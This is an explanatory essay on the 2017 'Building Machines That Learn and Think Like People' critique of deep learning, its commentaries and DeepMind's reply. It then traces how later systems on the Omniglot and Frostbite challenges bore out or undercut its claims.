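# "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People": the 2017 critique of deep learning and how it fared

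## Deep learning in 2016 and what the article said it lacked

*Building machines that learn and think like people* is an article about artificial intelligence (AI) and the human mind by the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake of New York University, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Samuel Gershman of Harvard. They posted a preprint in April 2016, and the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the final version in its 2017 volume as the target article for 27 commentaries. The four researchers compared the neural networks of the time with human learners, mostly on two small tasks. They argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world, and that the networks lacked what they would need to do the same.

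Deep learning trains layered networks of simple, neuron-like units by adjusting the strengths of their connections to improve the output. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used such a network to nearly halve the best previous error rate on the hardest image-recognition benchmark of the time. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a single design that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and played 29 of them at human level or above. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Press reports often credited these successes to brain-like computation. Lake and his co-authors doubted that human-level scores were evidence of human-like learning.

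Lake and colleagues contrasted pattern recognition with model building. In pattern recognition, prediction is primary, and the learner uses a large set of examples to find which features of the input go with a given label, value or action. In model building, the learner constructs a representation of how the world works and uses it to explain what it sees, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. Lake and colleagues did not equate neural networks with pattern recognition. They granted that some neural network research of the 1980s was close to model building, and they expected future networks to acquire the capacities they found missing.

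### The Characters Challenge

On MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digit recognition, the best neural networks misread only 0.2% of new images, about the same error rate as people. The networks trained on 6,000 images of each digit, but a person can learn an unfamiliar character from one example. The person can then recognise the character in someone else's handwriting, draw a new copy, break it into its strokes, and make up another character that would fit in the same alphabet. The Characters Challenge is to build a machine that can do all of this from equally little data.

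Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had already offered a partial answer in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, a 2015 paper in *Science*. It introduced Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program is probabilistic, meaning that it makes random choices as it runs, so each run gives a slightly different drawing.

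BPL starts from a library of primitive pen movements, which it learned from recordings of people drawing. To create a new type of character (an "A" in the abstract, say), it picks a number of strokes, and a number of movements for each stroke, with the frequencies it found in real alphabets. It chooses the movements in sequence, each depending on the one before, and joins them into a smooth curve with a definite shape and size. A relation then places each stroke, which may begin independently of the others, or at the start, at the end or somewhere along an earlier one. To produce a token, meaning one particular drawing of the character, BPL varies the curves slightly at random, sets the exact starting points, and may stretch or tilt the whole drawing. It then lays ink along the strokes and converts the result into a black-and-white image, leaving the value of each pixel partly to chance.

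In symbols, with ψ for the type, θ for a token and I for an image, the probability of a character and one drawing of it is P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ). For M drawings of the same character, the token and image terms repeat:

$$P(\psi, \theta^{(1)}, \ldots, \theta^{(M)}, I^{(1)}, \ldots, I^{(M)}) = P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)})\,P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi)$$

To recognize a character, BPL runs this process backwards, looking for the programs most likely to have produced the image. There are too many possible programs to check them all, so a fast first pass proposes candidate stroke sequences and a slower search refines the best ones. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits those programs to it and computes how probable the second image is given the first.

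For the test, Lake and his co-authors collected Omniglot, a dataset of images and recorded pen strokes for 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In the one-shot task, a person or model sees a single character and has to pick out another drawing of it from 20 characters of the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time, and people were wrong 4.5% of the time. After background training on 30 other alphabets, BPL had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.5% for an ordinary convolutional network (the type then standard for images, which applies the same small filters across the whole image) and 8.0% for a "Siamese" network that its designers had optimised for this task.

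Because few people know 30 alphabets, Lake and colleagues also retrained several models on only five, using two different sets. BPL's error rate barely changed, at 4.3% and 4.0%, but the convolutional network's was much worse, at 24.0% and 22.3%. The convolutional network's results are the source of the 23% error rate for networks that the target article compares with 4% for people. In the preprint of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) attribute the 23% to the best neural network classifiers, which is a little too strong. It is the score of the ordinary convolutional network, which the Siamese network had outperformed with 30 alphabets.

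BPL also drew characters. Judges who saw nine human copies of a new character beside nine of BPL's correctly identified BPL's set 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For characters invented in the style of a given alphabet, they were right 49% of the time. They did somewhat better, 59%, when they watched films of the drawing in progress, so the order and direction of BPL's strokes were not quite human.

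It is hard to judge from the scores alone how far this supports the target article. BPL learned from recorded pen strokes as well as images, while the networks pretrained on images only. Its designers also built the causal account of handwriting into the model by hand, though they thought a deeper version might learn it. Their experiments with damaged versions of BPL are better evidence because they keep most of the model fixed. A version that could use only a single stroke, and so could not combine parts, erred 14.0% of the time, and a version with part of its background learning disrupted erred 11.0%. Even the intact BPL did not represent symmetry, parallel lines, or the optional bar on a 7.

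### The Frostbite Challenge

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and the player must enter the finished igloo before time runs out. Birds, bears and cold water are deadly, while fish give extra points. The game requires planning several moves ahead, and it was one of the games the DQN played badly.

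The DQN combines a convolutional network with a simple learning rule called Q-learning. It uses the screen to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. The method is "model-free" because it represents how much reward tends to follow an action, but not what the action does to the floes or the igloo.

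DeepMind trained the DQN on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours (38 days) of play, and replayed each frame roughly eight more times during training. The professional games tester who set the human standard had about two hours of practice per game. On Frostbite, the trained DQN scored less than 10% of what the tester did.

Later variants narrowed or closed that gap, depending on the variant and the version of the target article. The preprint reports 83% of the tester's score for one variant and 96% for another, using a test called "human starts", which begins games from positions sampled from human play. This guards against a program succeeding by memorising one long sequence of moves, which is possible because Atari games are deterministic. The published article keeps the 83% but gives 172% for the other variant, so by the time it was in print, a network could outscore the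 tester on at least one measure. The article's learning curves come from the standard test, in which every game starts at the beginning with some added randomness.

The remaining difference was in learning speed. According to Lake and colleagues, the variant that reached 172% of the tester's average score was at 44% after 200 hours of play, 8% after 100 hours and under 2% after five, about the level of random play. Ullman and Tenenbaum each tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. The tester averaged 4,335 points over 30 sessions; Ullman scored 7,810 after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum 6,710 after no more than 20. This evidence is informal, since it comes from single sessions by two people with a stake in the outcome, but that can't explain a gap between minutes and hundreds of hours. The published text also makes a looser claim, that people do better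 after minutes than deep networks do after almost a thousand hours. This holds for the original DQN but had become doubtful for the newest variant, whose score of about 7,460 points was lower than Ullman's but higher than Tenenbaum's.

The Frostbite challenge involves flexibility as well as learning speed. A player might be asked to get the lowest possible score, finish as close to 300 points as possible without going over, barely beat a friend, touch every ice floe exactly once, or die as fast as possible. A person who knows the game can start on any of these goals right away. The DQN cannot, because its Q values are sums of one particular reward and are all wrong under a new goal. A player with a model of the game can keep the model and use it to plan for the new goal. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" conjectures that a competent player would adapt with little or no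 extra learning, and states that merely changing the game's colours would devastate the DQN's play. Both claims seem very likely to be right, though the article tests neither.

### The ingredients

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" describes what people bring to such tasks as a set of "ingredients", meaning any capacity that plays an active role in human learning, whether innate or learned. It calls two of them "start-up software" because infants have them long before they could play a video game.

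Intuitive physics is the everyday grasp of how objects persist, move and collide. By two months, infants expect objects to hold together, follow smooth paths and not pass through each other. How the mind does this is less settled, but the article favours the idea that it runs rough simulations, as a game's physics engine does. A Frostbite player with this grasp sees floes and birds as objects that persist, and so can treat a bear in a later level as another object to take into account.

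Intuitive psychology is the everyday understanding of other agents' goals, beliefs and desires. Someone who watches an expert avoid the birds in the video game Frostbite can conclude that birds are dangerous without ever having died from one. One possible explanation is that people rely on cues, such as "whoever blocks another's path is bad". Lake and his co-authors object that this would take too many cues, because each new situation adds another condition. Blocking an agent is helpful if the agent was heading for a box with something harmful inside, but paternalistic if the agent knew about the harm and wanted the box anyway.

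They prefer inverse planning. A planning model takes an agent's desires, its beliefs and the effects of its possible actions, and works out which actions serve the desires most efficiently. The observer assumes that other people plan roughly in this way, and runs the model in reverse:

$$P(\text{goals, beliefs} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goals, beliefs})\,P(\text{goals, beliefs})$$

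If birds were harmless, an efficient player would take the short route across the floes, but the expert takes a detour. The detour is improbable if birds are harmless and quite probable if the expert believes they kill, so the observer shifts towards the second hypothesis. The same method handles the box examples without new rules, since only the beliefs and desires change. It can also handle nested reasoning, as when one agent reasons about what another thinks of a third.

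The remaining ingredients concern learning. One is compositionality, which means building new representations by combining known parts. BPL makes new characters from strokes it has already learned. A Frostbite screen contains many copies of a few kinds of object, so what a player learns about one floe applies to all of them.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" calls a model causal if it resembles the process that produced the data. This is narrower than being able to generate data, since some neural networks of the time could produce convincing handwritten digits by steps unrelated to writing. The steps in Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) resemble the movements of a pen, at least in outline.

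Learning-to-learn means learning new tasks faster through experience of related ones. A single drawing of a character doesn't show how much drawings of that character vary. BPL can generalise appropriately from one only because it has learned from its background alphabets how much people's handwriting varies in general. Neural networks had a form of learning-to-learn too. One system that first learned 13 Atari games by imitation could then reach certain scores on a new game in one or two million frames, while a DQN trained from scratch needed four or five million. Even one million frames is more than four hours of play, and Lake and colleagues estimated, anecdotally, that a person would need a few minutes.

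"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" keeps a role for pattern recognition, because rich models are slow to reason with and people act fast. It suggests that a network could learn to guess the answers that slow inference would reach, much as BPL's quick first pass proposes strokes for the slower search to refine. It also cites evidence that the brain has both model-free and model-based learning systems, and that well-practised skills shift from the model-based system to the faster model-free one.

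### Three claims, held with different confidence

The article makes three claims that could stand or fall separately:

1. These ingredients explain why people learn so quickly and flexibly.
2. The AI systems of 2016 lacked them.
3. Training a generic neural network on more data was unlikely to produce them.

Claim 1 is about people, and its support comes mostly from developmental psychology. BPL provides weaker support by showing that a model with some of these ingredients can match people on a narrow task, which does not establish that people do it the same way. Lake and his colleagues acknowledge this in the preprint, where they say they "cannot be sure" how people acquire their knowledge of characters and think only that people might resemble BPL.

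Claim 2 is about machines as they stood in 2016, and it is also carefully worded. "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" describes the ingredients as missing from "most" learning systems and "certainly not all present together". It says the DQN "probably" did not divide the screen into objects, and it credits image-recognition networks with "at least a limited notion of compositionality" because their deeper layers respond to parts of objects. PhysNet, a Facebook network, could judge from a picture whether a tower of blocks would fall, and it matched people on photographs of real towers. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer that one question about towers of two to four cubes.

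AlphaGo fits the claim less well because it combined its networks with a search through possible future moves, which the article counted in its favour. The article criticised how much play AlphaGo needed and how little of its learning could transfer to variants of the game. It had learned from perhaps 100 million games or more, while Lee Sedol had played some 50,000 in his whole life. A good human player can adjust to a board of another shape, or to rules under which the first capture wins, but the article predicted that AlphaGo would need reprogramming and retraining for many such variants.

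Claim 3 is a forecast, and Lake and colleagues hedge it far more than the rest. They are agnostic about where the ingredients come from. When a reviewer objected that human players start with years of experience and the DQN with none, they agreed and said that this was their point. They allow that learning many related tasks could "conceivably" produce the ingredients, but suspect that conventional networks would still not generalise as people do. They sympathise with the hope that enough data, rich enough tasks and enough computing power will succeed, and think it deserves further exploration, but are "not sure it is a realistic one".

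Their reason was that evolution and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, change different things. Evolution produced brains with these ingredients by varying their structure, over millions of years and with countless dead ends. Gradient descent changes only the strengths of the connections within a fixed architecture. If the right representations require a different architecture, training may fail "regardless of how much training data are available". Researchers did try new architectures by hand, but the authors thought an automatic search would probably be as slow and halting as evolution. They thought it would be quicker to build in something like an infant's knowledge from the start. This argument depends on whether such structures can form in the connection strengths of a large fixed network. The authors suspected they might not, but had no experiment or proof. They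 also called their main points "orthogonal" to this question, which seems right for claim 1, since it would hold even if a network acquired every ingredient from data alone.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" says little about language. Lake and his colleagues knew this would look odd, since they wrote that machines "lag strikingly" behind people in this ability. They left it aside because children have intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and rapid model building before they master language, and seem to draw on these abilities to learn what words mean. They therefore thought research on those earlier abilities should come first and would help to explain language later. They still considered language essential, because it lets older children reason about things far beyond what they can see, and learn faster by describing new ideas in terms of old ones. The full project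 of building human-like machines, they concluded, "must have language at its core".

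## The 2017 commentaries, DeepMind's reply and the authors' response

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the 27 commentaries together with a closing response from the original authors. Most commentators accepted that the ingredients matter and that the machines of the time fell well short of people. They disagreed mainly about where the ingredients come from and what form they take in the mind. The response, *Ingredients of intelligence* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), sorted the disagreements into three old debates, and critics had attacked the original paper from both sides in each. The debates were nature against nurture, coherent theories against fragments, and symbolic against sub-symbolic representation, which spreads knowledge over many connection strengths instead of storing it as separate symbols and rules.

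### Building the ingredients in or learning them

Nineteen DeepMind researchers, including two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, replied in *Building machines that learn and think for themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett et al., 2017). They accepted the article's ingredients as goals for AI research and agreed that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models, but they put autonomy first. An autonomous agent, in their sense, learns its own models of the world and its own ways of using them, with as little hand engineering as possible.

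Botvinick and colleagues doubted that hand engineering could go far enough. Lake and his co-authors had taken no position on where the ingredients come from, so a designer could build detailed knowledge of a subject into the machine, as BPL's designers did with pen strokes. Physics and theory of mind can be handled this way because mature sciences of both already exist, but it is much less clear that anyone could write a comparable model of human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even Frostbite is hard if the designer has to supply everything a player knows about igloos, cold water, polar bears and extra lives. Learning systems had also overtaken more hand-crafted ones in object recognition, speech recognition, translation and Go, though Botvinick and colleagues conceded that many of these successes took large amounts of data and were essentially model-free.

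In 2016 Danilo Rezende, one of the 19, and his colleagues described a neural network that could draw plausible new examples of an Omniglot character after seeing it once. Lake and his co-authors objected that it needed extensive pre-training. Botvinick and colleagues replied that BPL had its own "pre-training", because the people who designed it drew on a large volume of experience. Rezende's network also worked on pictures of human faces without any change to its design, whereas BPL's basic parts are pen strokes.

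This is a good point, and Lake and his co-authors never answered it directly. If BPL's knowledge of handwriting came from its designers, its low error rate cannot show that building knowledge in takes less experience overall than learning it. The error rate still shows how well a learner can do once it has the knowledge, which is what matters for claim 1. In *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains*, Kriegeskorte and Mok (2017) made a different criticism. They wrote that BPL uses a realistic amount of data but an unrealistic amount of computation, so models like it do not always scale up to complex problems.

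The DeepMind group was happy to build general assumptions into a network, such as the assumption in convolutional networks that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. One of their examples was a network with a built-in assumption that a physical scene consists of objects and relations. It learned from data how the objects affect each other, and it worked on scenes where the number of objects differed from any in training. The target article had said that neural network researchers had yet to attempt this test.

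They had most hope for meta-learning, in which a network practises on a long series of small learning problems. Training slowly adjusts the network's connections so that it gets better at solving each problem from a few examples. The trained network can then learn something new quickly by storing the examples in a memory, without changing its connections. The designer never has to write down the prior knowledge, because the network acquires it during training. Such networks had already managed one-shot classification of Omniglot characters, so the target article's description of neural network learning as a gradual adjustment of connection strengths was becoming out of date.

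Another reason Botvinick and colleagues preferred learned models was that a model should fit the tasks an agent faces. Newtonian mechanics is good enough for everyday life but too crude for a particle physicist, and a model with every detail would be impractical to learn or run. An agent also needs a way to use its model, and it can learn both together so that they suit each other. Botvinick and colleagues also defended model-free learning and thought it too early to give it only a supporting role. People rely on it heavily, and since 2015 better exploration and better use of memory had reduced the amount of play that systems like the DQN needed.

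In their response, Lake and colleagues agreed that autonomy is valuable, and that children learn without an engineer adjusting their algorithms. But they argued that evolution may have done that engineering beforehand, in which case a machine that learns like a person might also need a lot of built-in structure. They restated claim 3 more firmly. They had been "not sure" in the article, but now wrote that genuine intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and compositionality were "unlikely to emerge from gradient-based learning in a relatively generic neural network". They also wrote that more processors and bigger datasets would not be enough without fundamental innovations.

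They had little new evidence for the firmer wording. Their main support was that DeepMind's systems, which started with less structure than they recommended, had not come close to human speed and flexibility on the Characters and Frostbite challenges. That was true in 2017, but only of networks of a certain size, trained in a certain way. The wording also makes the forecast hard to refute, because a sceptic can always deny that a network's grasp of physics is "genuine" or that a successful network was "generic".

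Lake and colleagues made a stronger argument when they pointed out that DeepMind also built knowledge into its systems. AlphaGo received hand-written features of the game, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether a "ladder" (a standard chasing sequence in Go) would succeed. They suggested that researchers willing to build in such features might also consider building in objects and agents. They added that DeepMind had acknowledged that intuitive physics and psychology could usefully be built in, but this overstates DeepMind's position. Botvinick and colleagues had said only that hand design is unusually feasible in those two areas.

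The two groups were closer than this exchange suggests. Lake and his co-authors described their method as finding out which representations work and then asking how a machine could learn them. For instance, Tenenbaum first used a hand-written grammar to discover structure in data, and in 2016 he and Lake published a method that learned some of the same structures without one. The DeepMind group cited the 2016 method as a sign that they might all be on "slowly converging paths".

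Elizabeth Spelke, whose research on infants the target article relied on, argued for more innate knowledge. In *Intelligent machines and human minds*, Spelke and Blass (2017) cited experiments on animals that can move about soon after birth and on animals raised in controlled surroundings. These animals can track a hidden object or navigate by the shape of a space the first time they need to. Most animals must solve some problems on the first attempt, such as telling firm ground from a teetering rock. Spelke and Blass concluded that systems that get their structure from massive amounts of data cannot plausibly explain how any animal begins to learn. This is strong evidence about animals, but it has less bearing on claim 3, because a machine could acquire the same abilities in a way that no animal does.

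Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues (2017), in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, expected general-purpose learning to be enough. The group, which included James McClelland, a leading figure in the neural network research of the 1980s, doubted that evolution could have supplied start-up software for something as recent as writing. They proposed making training richer. Someone learning chess learns from the result of each game, but also from predicting the opponent's moves, explaining positions, enjoying the capture of a piece and listening to a teacher explain the tactic. All these tasks use the same internal representation, so it has to capture what they have in common, and this speeds up later learning. The group's best example was a network that had trained on translation between several pairs of languages and could then translate between pairs it had never practised. For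 meta-learning, they suggested tasks that people constantly face in human culture, such as following written instructions or explaining their own behaviour convincingly. Lake and colleagues replied, as they did to DeepMind, that researchers should pursue the proposal vigorously but that it might not be realistic.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The target article emphasized that the DQN had almost 500 times as much practice at Frostbite as the human tester. In *Deep-learning networks and the functional architecture of executive control*, the psychologist Richard Cooper (2017) objected that this figure leaves out everything the tester had learned before playing the game. He wrote that networks need so much practice "precisely because they bring nothing but a learning algorithm to the task". A child's experience is broad, involves several senses, and builds new skills on old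 ones. Cooper thought it was unreasonable to criticize networks for their training regime until someone had trained one in that way. With such training a network might acquire intuitive physics and psychology, although he called this no more than a promise. He also thought it would need separate subsystems to set goals, notice when a plan was failing and switch to another.

Lake and colleagues told Cooper, as they had told their reviewer, that this prior knowledge is their point. They had also considered a version of the objection that counts evolution as a very long period of pre-training.

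This works as a defence of claim 1, but it is a concession that weakens the case for claim 3. The human player and the DQN differ in experience and perhaps also in built-in structure, so we cannot tell from the gap in learning speed which difference is responsible. Finding out would require a network with roughly a person's breadth of experience, which nobody had in 2017.

Two other commentaries improved the evidence from Atari. Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017), in *Avoiding frostbite*, recruited 20 people online to play Frostbite for five minutes. Half of them first read a short description of how the game works, adapted from a figure caption in the target article. Those players averaged 2,440 points, and the others averaged 1,333. The best player in the instructed group reached 7,720 after two minutes. The experiment was small, but it is better evidence than the scores of two of the article's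 own authors. On the learning curve in the target article, the best network passed the uninstructed players' average between 100 and 200 hours of play, and at 200 hours it was still below the instructed players' average.

Tessler and his co-authors used the result to argue that the article had neglected learning from other people, mainly through language. Lake and colleagues agreed that such learning is essential and said their own recent experiments had shown the same benefit, but they still thought work on language should come later.

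The other result bears on the target article's untested claim that new colours would ruin the DQN's play. George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, reported that when he and his colleagues at the AI company Vicarious changed just the brightness of the screen in the game Breakout, the network played much worse. He gave no figures, but the result supports claim 2.

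### Simulators, theories and fragments

The target article's comparison of intuitive physics to a video game's physics engine comes from a more specific hypothesis that a person looking at a scene builds a rough internal copy of it, in which objects have position, mass and friction, and then runs the copy forward to predict what will happen.

In 2013 Peter Battaglia (later one of the 19 DeepMind authors), Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum tested the idea on towers of wooden blocks. Their model treats the viewer's estimate of the scene as slightly uncertain, so it runs the simulation several times from slightly different starting positions. The judged probability that the tower will fall is the share of runs in which it does:

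$$P(\text{fall}) \approx \frac{\text{number of runs in which the tower falls}}{\text{total number of runs}}$$

The model's predictions matched adults' judgements closely, and better than PhysNet's did. A simulator can also answer new questions without new training, such as what would happen if someone bumped the table, glued two blocks together or replaced the wood with ice. A pattern recogniser might need new examples for each case.

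Davis and Marcus (2017), in *Causal generative models are just a start*, agreed that people need rich models, but doubted that the models are simulators. If you carry some small creatures in a closed steel box, you know they will stay inside as long as it remains shut, even if you don't know what the creatures are, how they move, where in the box they started or what path the box took. A simulator needs all of that information to run. It also computes the position and speed of every object at closely spaced instants, and Davis and Marcus saw no evidence that people routinely do this.

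They also criticised the engine for being better than people at some problems. The software from the tower study could easily handle a balance beam, which obeys the same physics as a tower of blocks and is simpler to analyse, yet people often get balance beams wrong. Most people also find gyroscopes baffling.

Lake and colleagues replied that a game engine is a crude approximation too, with simplified shapes and coarse steps in time, and that experiments would have to settle how crude the mental version is, if it exists at all. This answers the complaint about excessive detail but not the other two. Crudeness alone would tend to produce scattered errors, but Davis and Marcus described large, systematic ones. A simulator could get the box problem right by simulating many invented sets of creatures and finding that none escaped, but this is a very roundabout way to conclude that solid things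 do not pass through each other.

Davis and Marcus suggested that a model could instead be a set of constraints. This fits the evidence from infants rather well, since the principles two-month-olds respect look more like constraints than a simulation. The case for intuitive physics as an ingredient therefore does not depend on the physics engine.

A broader objection was that much human knowledge is too patchy to count as a theory. Chater and Oaksford (2017), in *Theories or fragments?*, cited the finding that people feel they understand how a fridge or a crossbow works but can give only sketchy, incoherent explanations when asked. They added that people's intuitions contradict each other, which is why scientists and philosophers must work so hard to reconcile them. They compared the mind to case law, in which judges decide new cases by finding precedents and stretching them to fit, and which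 works surprisingly well without a single underlying theory. People, they argued, likewise deal with new situations by adapting fragments of past experience.

Lake and colleagues accepted that much of what people know is shallow, and that people may put some small theories together on the spot. But they argued that this knowledge still depends on causal structure. Someone who has never seen a fridge can tell that it is heavy and rigid and will not move by itself. Reasoning from precedents also requires a standard of similarity. A judge, for example, compares the nature of the offence rather than the plaintiff's surname. By this argument, remembered examples are useful because people store them with their causal structure. The compromise is reasonable, but it narrows the article's position. The strong claim about theories now covers only a few core subjects that infants already grasp, and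 much of adult knowledge could be as fragmentary as Chater and Oaksford say.

### Explicit and implicit models

Some commentators thought neural networks were already building models. Çağlar and Hanson (2017), in *Back to the future*, argued that the article recognised only explicit models, with separate symbols for objects and relations. They noted that decades of work on Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense facts and rules, had not produced human-like performance. Much human knowledge, such as how to throw a fast ball, is hard to write down as rules. A network can learn such a skill from examples, and in their view what it learns contains an implicit model.

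Çağlar and Hanson's evidence came from how networks learn to sort things into categories. Single-layer networks improve quickly at first and then level off. Deep networks plateau first and then improve rapidly, which Çağlar and Hanson took as a sign that the early layers build a scaffold for the later ones. They also found that each layer learned to represent something like a prototype of each category. These results show that deep networks do more than memorise examples. But a prototype of a category is much less than a model of how the world works, and many different processes could produce the same learning curve.

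In *Evidence from machines that learn and think like people*, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner (2017) wanted more use of symbols. They held that people learn largely by analogy, which means lining up the relations in one situation with those in another. They estimated that simulating human performance on such tasks takes 10 to 100 relations per example, while the networks of the time had difficulty with one or two. They also thought that everyday physics is qualitative. People know that more heat makes water boil sooner without needing the equations. One of their programs learned intuitive ideas of force from a series of sketches, and moved from simpler to more complex ideas in the same order as children do.

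Lake and colleagues declined to take a side between symbolic systems and neural networks. They wrote that a fully symbolic system could build models, and so could a network with a few minimal symbols such as "object", or even one with no symbols in the usual sense. They cared about whether a system can acquire a new model quickly and then use it for new tasks without retraining. This made the ingredients easier to test, because researchers could look for them in a system's behaviour without first agreeing on what counts as a symbol.

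### Other ingredients, and the risks

Many commentators proposed additions to the paper's list of ingredients. Clegg and Corriveau (2017), in *Children begin with the same start-up software, but their software updates are cultural*, pointed out that children in the United States, China and Iran come to understand false beliefs at different ages. MacLennan (2017), in *Benefits of embodiment*, argued that animals learn physics by moving a body through the world, while Güss and Dörner (2017), in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*, thought any theory of intelligence incomplete without needs and feelings. Lake and colleagues agreed that all of these matter in the long run, but they had chosen ingredients they thought researchers could implement within a few years, and they did not know where to begin with many of the additions. They resisted the idea that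 learning physics requires a real body, since an agent in a virtual world could also push things and feel the result.

In *Thinking like animals or thinking like colleagues?*, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Enoch Lambert (2017) expected machines to converse in natural language long before they had real interests of their own, and so before they could bear responsibility for anything. They wanted such systems to act only as co-pilots, with their known gaps fully disclosed and the human user strictly liable for any harm. Lake and colleagues welcomed the discussion but saw no existential risk for the foreseeable future. They wrote that superintelligent AI was so far away that it was hard to plan for except in the most general sense, partly because machines were still far from human-like learning and partly because they thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to close the distance.

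## Specialised neural networks take on the challenges, 2017 to 2023

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers built systems for separate parts of the target article's programme: learning characters, playing Atari games, combining words in new ways and predicting how objects move. Most could do only one kind of task, but their designers chose very different mixtures of built-in structure and learning. This makes the systems useful evidence on claim 3, that training a generic network on more data was unlikely to produce the ingredients.

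### Characters

Omniglot became a standard test of one-shot learning, and by 2018 several networks had lower error rates than the people in the original experiment, who erred 4.5% of the time. In *The Omniglot challenge*, their three-year progress report on the dataset, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) explained why they didn't think these results were conclusive.

Most of the low error rates came from an easier test that mixed characters from different alphabets instead of taking them all from one. Researchers also gave the networks more training data. They used 40 alphabets instead of 30 and counted each character's rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as separate characters, which raised the total from 964 to 4,800.

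Lake and colleagues retrained the prototypical network, one of the best meta-learning systems, on the original task. Its error rate was 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the easier test, and no better than that of the ordinary convolutional network of 2015. Adding rotated characters reduced the rate to 6.0%. With only five background alphabets, the prototypical network's error rates on the two sets were 30.8% and 29.3%, worse than the ordinary network's and far worse than BPL's. Meta-learning did produce one-shot learning, but it needed many more alphabets than most people ever see.

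One network beat both BPL and people on the within-alphabet task, with an error rate of 1.5%. It compared two images by switching back and forth between them, and it was trained on rotated and randomly distorted characters. Lake and colleagues accepted the distortions as a rough substitute for ordinary visual experience, but they objected to the rotations because most people know only one or a few alphabets. That is a fair objection to calling the learning human-like, but it isn't evidence that networks cannot do the task. The five-alphabet limit is also a guess, and it leaves out everything else a person has seen or drawn. Without extra characters, the best neural result was an error rate of 7.3%, from a network designed with a more explicit notion of parts.

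Classification was also only one of five tasks. The challenge was to do all five with a single model, and nobody had tried that with a new system. The networks that did best at classification could only compare images, so they could not draw. Other networks drew new examples of a character. Some were convincing, but many varied too much or hardly at all. Human judges had struggled to tell BPL's drawings from people's, but nobody had given the networks' drawings the same test. Inventing characters in the style of a given alphabet remained "wide open", since the networks' attempts were often blurry. Lake and colleagues thought inventing characters freely was within reach, though nobody had checked whether the networks were copying their training data. Breaking a character into its strokes had received little attention.

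### Atari scores and learning speed

DeepMind settled the question of raw score in 2020. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, described the first deep learning system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Agent57 is model-free, like the DQN, but it explores much better. It adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations to the reward from the game:

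$$r_j = r^{\text{game}} + \beta_j\, r^{\text{novelty}}$$

Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight β on novelty and its own time horizon. A separate routine tracks which policies score well and uses those more often. Very little of this is specific to any game, but the system needs an enormous amount of practice. It passed the human benchmark on 51 games within five billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. At 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of play.

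Agent57 scored 541,281 on Frostbite, compared with 4,335 for the professional tester. The comparison somewhat overstates Agent57's advantage, because it could play for up to 30 minutes per game, while the tester's sessions lasted at most five minutes. Even so, the original complaint that deep networks play Frostbite badly was out of date.

The complaint about how much practice the networks needed lasted longer. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented MEME, a more efficient DeepMind successor that passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. After 200 million frames, the same amount of practice as the DQN, MEME scored 136,692 on Frostbite. It did just as well in a version of the game that randomly ignores some of the player's actions, so it had not simply memorised a sequence of moves.

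Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed learning speed in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. Their system, EfficientZero, had two hours to learn each of 26 games, about as long as the human tester had. It learns a model of each game, using a network that turns the screen into a compact internal state and predicts the next state and reward from that state and an action. A built-in search procedure then uses the model to explore imagined sequences of actions before the system acts. The system has no built-in concept of objects.

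EfficientZero's median score across the 26 games was 109% and its mean was 194%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. It beat the tester in 14 games. Its most important improvement over MuZero, the DeepMind system it built on, was a requirement that the predicted next state match the state computed from the real next screen. When Ye and colleagues removed this requirement, the mean fell to 88%. This is good evidence for the target article's view that learning a model of the world speeds up everything else. It also counts against the view that a designer has to supply the model's parts, since EfficientZero learned its model from pixels and rewards.

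But Frostbite was one of EfficientZero's failures. The system scored 296 points, about 5% of the way from random play's score to the tester's. SPR, an earlier model-free system, scored 1,822 with the same two hours of play.

| Player | Practice | Frostbite score | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Random play | none | 65 | Ye and colleagues |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 296 | Ye and colleagues |
| SPR | 2 hours | 1,822 | Ye and colleagues |
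| Human tester | about 2 hours | 4,335 | Ye and colleagues |
| MEME | about 925 hours | 136,692 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| Agent57, early in training | about 4,600 hours | 980 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| MEME | about 4,600 hours | 526,240 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
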